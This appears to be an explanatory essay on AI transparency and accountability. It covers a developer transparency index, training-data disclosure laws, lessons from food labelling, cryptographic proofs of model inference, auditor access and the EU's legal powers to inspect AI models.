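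Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good score. Among developers whose main models are open, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

### Did the index change anything?

The second edition provides good evidence that a scorecard can get companies to disclose more. It used the same 100 indicators as the first. The researchers asked companies for reports, in which the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company that had also been in the first edition disclosed something new, and several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used for training. Because this information appeared in reports the researchers had requested, it is hard to attribute the disclosures to anything else. Some of the gains were easy, though, such as stating that a company hadn't used human labour to create its data.

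The effect may last only as long as companies want to take part. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They suggest that big companies try to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, the index can encourage a company at the bottom to catch up with its competitors, but will do little to make them more open once they all score about 35.

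### Why a vague answer is often safer

If a developer names a collection of pirated books in its summary, the books' authors can use that as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. Shen and colleagues argue that this risk strongly discourages full disclosure, and that a company may rationally choose to break a disclosure law rather than expose itself to a copyright claim.

The sums in California make this easy to believe. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. At $2,500 per violation, it would take 600,000 violations of AB 2013 for the penalties to reach that amount. In the EU, the maximum fine for a very large company could match the settlement, so the incentive depends much more on whether the Commission imposes that fine.

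The published summaries fit this explanation. In August the AI Accountability Lab noted that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in any summary it had found. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary contained no information about which domains the company had scraped. Fear of lawsuits is one possible motive for leaving out domains, and another is that a list might help a competitor.

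Some of the developers with the best grades had less to fear from disclosure. Bria AI licensed its data, and the Apertus team says it honours opt-outs. Disclosure laws may therefore do more to show which developers were already careful than to change how the others behave.

The problem for lawmakers is that authors most need disclosure when developers may have used their work illegally, which is also when developers have the most reason to stay vague. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is lawful, developers will have less to hide, but the information will also be less useful to authors.

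### What happened with food labels

Shen and colleagues examine the comparison between data summaries and food labels and find it discouraging. They distinguish an *enforcement gap*, where nobody makes sure that companies disclose accurately, from an *impact gap*, where accurate disclosure doesn't change what anyone does.

American food labeling rules are poorly enforced. After tests in 1994 found false vitamin figures on almost half of products, the two responsible agencies stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, so competitors do much of the enforcement. The juice company POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims.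 Shen and colleagues add that food agencies employ many scientists, whereas the agencies that would have to check AI disclosures have few AI experts, if any.

A law can also push companies to disclose in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since a company runs less risk by reporting too much sesame than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. Similarly, Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material covers almost everything, so it protects the company without helping anyone choose.

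Even an accurate label changes conduct only if three conditions are met. First, people have to understand it, and American home buyers, who can receive 50 different disclosure forms with a federal loan, often don't. Second, they need a better product to switch to, but nearly all large language models learn from as much of the web as developers can collect. Third, it has to be easier for a company to satisfy them by improving the product than by rewording the label. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures mainly for journalists, researchers and non-profit organisations, which can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this, and without its grades few people would know that the domain lists were missing.

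### When disclosure does change what companies do

Food labelling has successes too, and the best known is the labelling of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Since 2006, American labels have had to show how much trans fat a product contains. Many manufacturers changed their recipes so that they could print a zero, which also helped people who never read labels. Government researchers found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults fell by 58 percent between 2000 and 2009. Some cities banned trans fats in restaurants during those years, so labelling wasn't the only cause.

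That rule had advantages that training data summaries mostly lack. The label gave a single number that a laboratory could check, and manufacturers could switch to other fats, whereas developers can't easily replace the large amounts of web data they train on.

The crawler's name comes closest to being an item on the EU form that outsiders can check. A newspaper that knows the name can request that the crawler stay off its site, then look in its own server records to see whether it visited anyway. A dishonest company could run a crawler under a false name, but if a company gives the real one, thousands of website owners can check the disclosure against their own records. Missing crawler names would be a good first target for the AI Office when it pursues gaps in the summaries.

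## Can a system be checked without publishing it?

Most disclosures give people much less to act on than a crawler's name does. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people too readily assume they can control a system once they can see inside it. Their ten limits of transparency include these four:

- Disclosure may change nothing if the people it exposes can ignore it. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have so far withstood demands for openness.
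- Seeing is not understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access to the system but couldn't say precisely where the fault lay.
- Published code describes one moment. If engineers keep adjusting a system, it may have changed before anyone finishes reading.
- An organisation can hide important facts by disclosing too much, for example by printing out hundreds of reams of records.

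Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, add that disclosure achieves little without a critical audience, meaning informed people willing to question what they see. The UK government let anyone examine its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions. The developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that openness had made people less inclined to dispute the results. This is only the developers' impression, but it fits with how long it took for anyone to search LAION-5B systematically.

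Even a critical expert can do little with a system she isn't allowed to see, but the system doesn't have to be public. An expert found the fault in New York's DNA program while a court order kept the code from the public.

### Sealing a rule before using it

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way to check decisions while the rule stays secret. It relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The bank from the loan example could use it like this:

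1. Before taking any applications, the bank combines its rule with a long random number, computes a short code from the two, and publishes the code. Any change to the rule would give a different code. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the rule and testing their guess.
2. For each applicant, the bank makes similar codes for her application and for its decision.
3. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces anyone who checks it that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed application, gives the sealed decision, and it reveals nothing else.
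4. If the applicant complains, a court can order the bank to open the envelopes. The bank can't swap a discriminatory rule for a neutral one, because the neutral rule wouldn't match the published code.

A checker can verify a calculation without seeing or repeating it, and a simple example shows the main trick. Suppose a company claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 4x + 2. After the company has committed to this claim, the checker picks a number at random, say 10. The left side is 11 × 12 = 132 and the right side is 142, so the claim is false. She would have missed the error only if she had picked 0, and real systems pick from billions of numbers or more. They turn the multiplications inside a model into equations of this kind, and disguise the numbers so that the checker learns only whether the two sides match.

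Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to the lottery through which the US State Department awards about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials pick the winners. Publishing the code wouldn't reassure them, because the program takes random numbers from the computer it runs on and gives different winners each time it runs. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy. Under the proposal, the department would commit to its program and to the applications, and a public ceremony would help produce the starting number for the draw. The department would then prove that the program, the applications and the starting number led to the announced winners.

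Nobody can tell from X's published code whether X runs it. A proof would also remove that doubt, because it shows that a particular program produced a particular result.

### A proved decision can still be unfair

The proof shows that the bank chose its rule in advance and used the same rule for everyone, but not that the rule is good. A bank could seal a rule that refuses everyone from one district and then correctly prove that it had followed the rule in every case.

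A proof can cover some properties of the rule as well. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender were reversed. But someone has to decide which properties matter, and a rule that ignores gender can still use a fact closely correlated with gender, such as a career break.

The proof also does not show that the inputs are accurate. If the bank wrongly records that an applicant has no job, it can still prove that it applied its rule correctly to that record. In the visa lottery, a corrupt official could add invented applicants before sealing the list and give their places to friends. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out.

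### What it costs to prove a language model's answer

People who pay to use a language model have a reason to want such proofs. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a company could secretly answer with a smaller model to save money. Customers would have trouble noticing because they see only the text.

The method is feasible for simple models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a framework that lets auditors run their own queries on a hidden model and get guaranteed answers. It works for logistic regression, the type of model behind the French benefits score.

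Large models are much harder to check, but the computation needed is falling quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the field and gives figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system of the same name and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026.

| System | Model weights | Time to produce a proof | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
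| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.02 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 0.01 seconds |

The three systems ran on different chips and prove somewhat different things, so the table is more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking them. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows the 1,024, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

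Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as long as the model takes to process the same text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what ordinary software needs to read the text. A company with 100 machines answering questions might therefore need several thousand more to prove every answer.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered such proofs. It rates the method as still needing research because the cost is far beyond what is commercially viable for the most advanced models. That seems right for everyday chat. But Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which would add very little to the cost of a loan decision.

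There are obstacles besides price. Sable doesn't hide the weights completely, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so it suits open-weight models. FlashProve does hide them. Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers, because ordinary chips round slightly differently each time. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. Two similar models lost less than two points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the replacement may be good enough to use. But a company would have to serve that version to its customers, because the proof would apply only to that version.

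Proofs take less computing if they cover only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a whole calculation and then proves only some layers, chosen at random, and has done this once for a model with 70 billion weights. If one layer in 80 were false and the checker drew eight, she would have a 10 percent chance of catching it. A company that had switched to another model would be much easier to catch than one that had made a small change, because it would have false layers throughout. Song's system also samples, but it works on the ordinary calculation instead of a whole-number version. At its default settings, a company could skip almost half the computing in every reply and still pass.

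*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and gives up the mathematical guarantee. It assumes that a different model would produce recognisably different numbers during the calculation. The company can then commit to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove an answer from the 7-billion-weight model used for comparison. This may be enough to deter a company from substituting a cheap model, but a court would probably want better evidence.

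Proofs about training are harder still. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well the finished model performs on inputs an auditor chooses, without proving each training step. This takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, but an author could not use the proof to find out whether her book was in the training data.

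### What auditors need to see

A cryptographic proof can verify a claim only if someone has already stated it precisely. Auditors can also look for faults nobody has thought of, and how many they find depends on what they are allowed to see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit cases and look at the results | Send invented applications and note which ones the bank approves |
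| Internals | Read the weights, follow the calculation, train a copy further | Read the formula and the cut-off |
| Documents and staff | Study how people built and tested the system, and question them | Ask why the model uses savings, and what happened to past borrowers |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a system's outputs. Suppose the bank's model used 40 yes-or-no facts and refused anyone with one particular combination of ten. On average, one in 1,024 randomly generated applications would have that combination, so an auditor who submitted 1,000 would have a 38 percent chance of never seeing it. If the combination involved 20 facts, she would almost certainly miss it.

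An auditor with the weights can search more effectively by calculating which changes to an application would lower the score most. She can also train a copy of a language model a little further to see what it could do if it didn't refuse requests. With the developer's documents, she can see what its staff tested and concentrate on what they left out. Kroll and colleagues call tests of inputs and outputs the least powerful method available for checking software in general.

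Developers worry that auditors will leak or steal a model's weights. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can work on the company's premises, or through a connection that lets her test the model's internals without copying them, under a contract that penalizes leaks. This is a reasonable answer for a few professional auditors but would be hard to extend to thousands of academics.

Outputs can still be enough when the auditor knows what to look for. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. The researchers didn't need the companies' permission, which is an advantage when a company would refuse.

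### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

One of the most important audits is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The audit depended on documents and records, including one hospital's patient records and the program's scores, and on knowing what the program had learned to predict.

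Among patients with the same high score, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The program used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program scored the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

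The program didn't use race as an input. Its owner could have proved cryptographically that it applied one rule to everybody and that the rule ignored race, but the proof wouldn't have revealed the fault. Examining the weights alone probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because the program was predicting costs much as its designers intended. The auditors found the fault by comparing the scores with the patients' health, and understood it because they knew what the designers had chosen to predict.

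### Legal rights to look inside

The hospital study depended on cooperation, but European law now gives some outsiders a right to see information that a company would prefer to keep private.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This may include data about how a platform recommends posts. The research must concern a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or public health. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must suggest other data that would serve the purpose.

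The detailed rules for internal data have applied only since 29 October 2025. A simpler part of Article 40, on data that anyone can see on a platform, has had more effect so far. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. Two months earlier, it had provisionally found Meta and TikTok in breach.

The AI Act gives the power to check general-purpose AI models to the Commission's AI Office instead of to researchers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can ask for the source code or for access through a technical connection, and the Commission can appoint independent experts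 to do the evaluation. The two articles cover all three levels of access in the table, except that the Office can't easily compel staff to talk.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The reported use of these powers so far is the round of information requests in August 2026. Evaluating a model is a much bigger job and will show whether the Office has enough experts.

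None of these three articles covers the bank, because it isn't a large platform and its loan formula isn't a general-purpose model. But the AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the Act's rules for these systems start in December 2027, Article 74 will give national authorities access to the systems' documentation and, where necessary, source code.

### Who checks the checker?

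A serious objection to auditing a system in private is that the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Auditors can be wrong, lazy or too friendly with the companies they examine.

Checking a system without publishing it depends partly on the auditor's independence, which money can obviously threaten. The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to have an independent audit every year, and an auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous year. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

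Reviewers who don't share the company's way of thinking are harder to find. Kemper and Kolkman describe a review by the US Congressional Budget Office of Pensim2, a British government model of pensions. The reviewers used the same type of model themselves, so they understood Pensim2 well but were unlikely to ask whether that type of model was a good idea.

Auditors can also publish their findings without publishing the system. A useful report states what they tested, what access they had, what they found and what the company refused to show them. Article 40 requires researchers to publish their findings, but Articles 91 and 92 contain no similar duty, and the AI Office has to protect trade secrets. If the office only announces that a model complies, the public will have little more evidence than the company's assurance.

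The best protection is to give someone else the right to repeat the test. If one auditor misses a certain fault 30 percent of the time, two who work independently will both miss it only 9 percent of the time, but if the second shares all the first one's assumptions, both will still miss it 30 percent of the time. The developer of the hospital program repeated the researchers' analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The developer and the researchers then worked on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

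A second auditor also has to know that she is testing the same system as the first. Kroll and colleagues note that officials in the United States have sometimes replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates. With a published commitment, any inspector who examined the machines could detect such a swap, because the new software wouldn't match the commitment. An AI developer could publish one for each model with almost no effort, even if proving every answer remains impractical.
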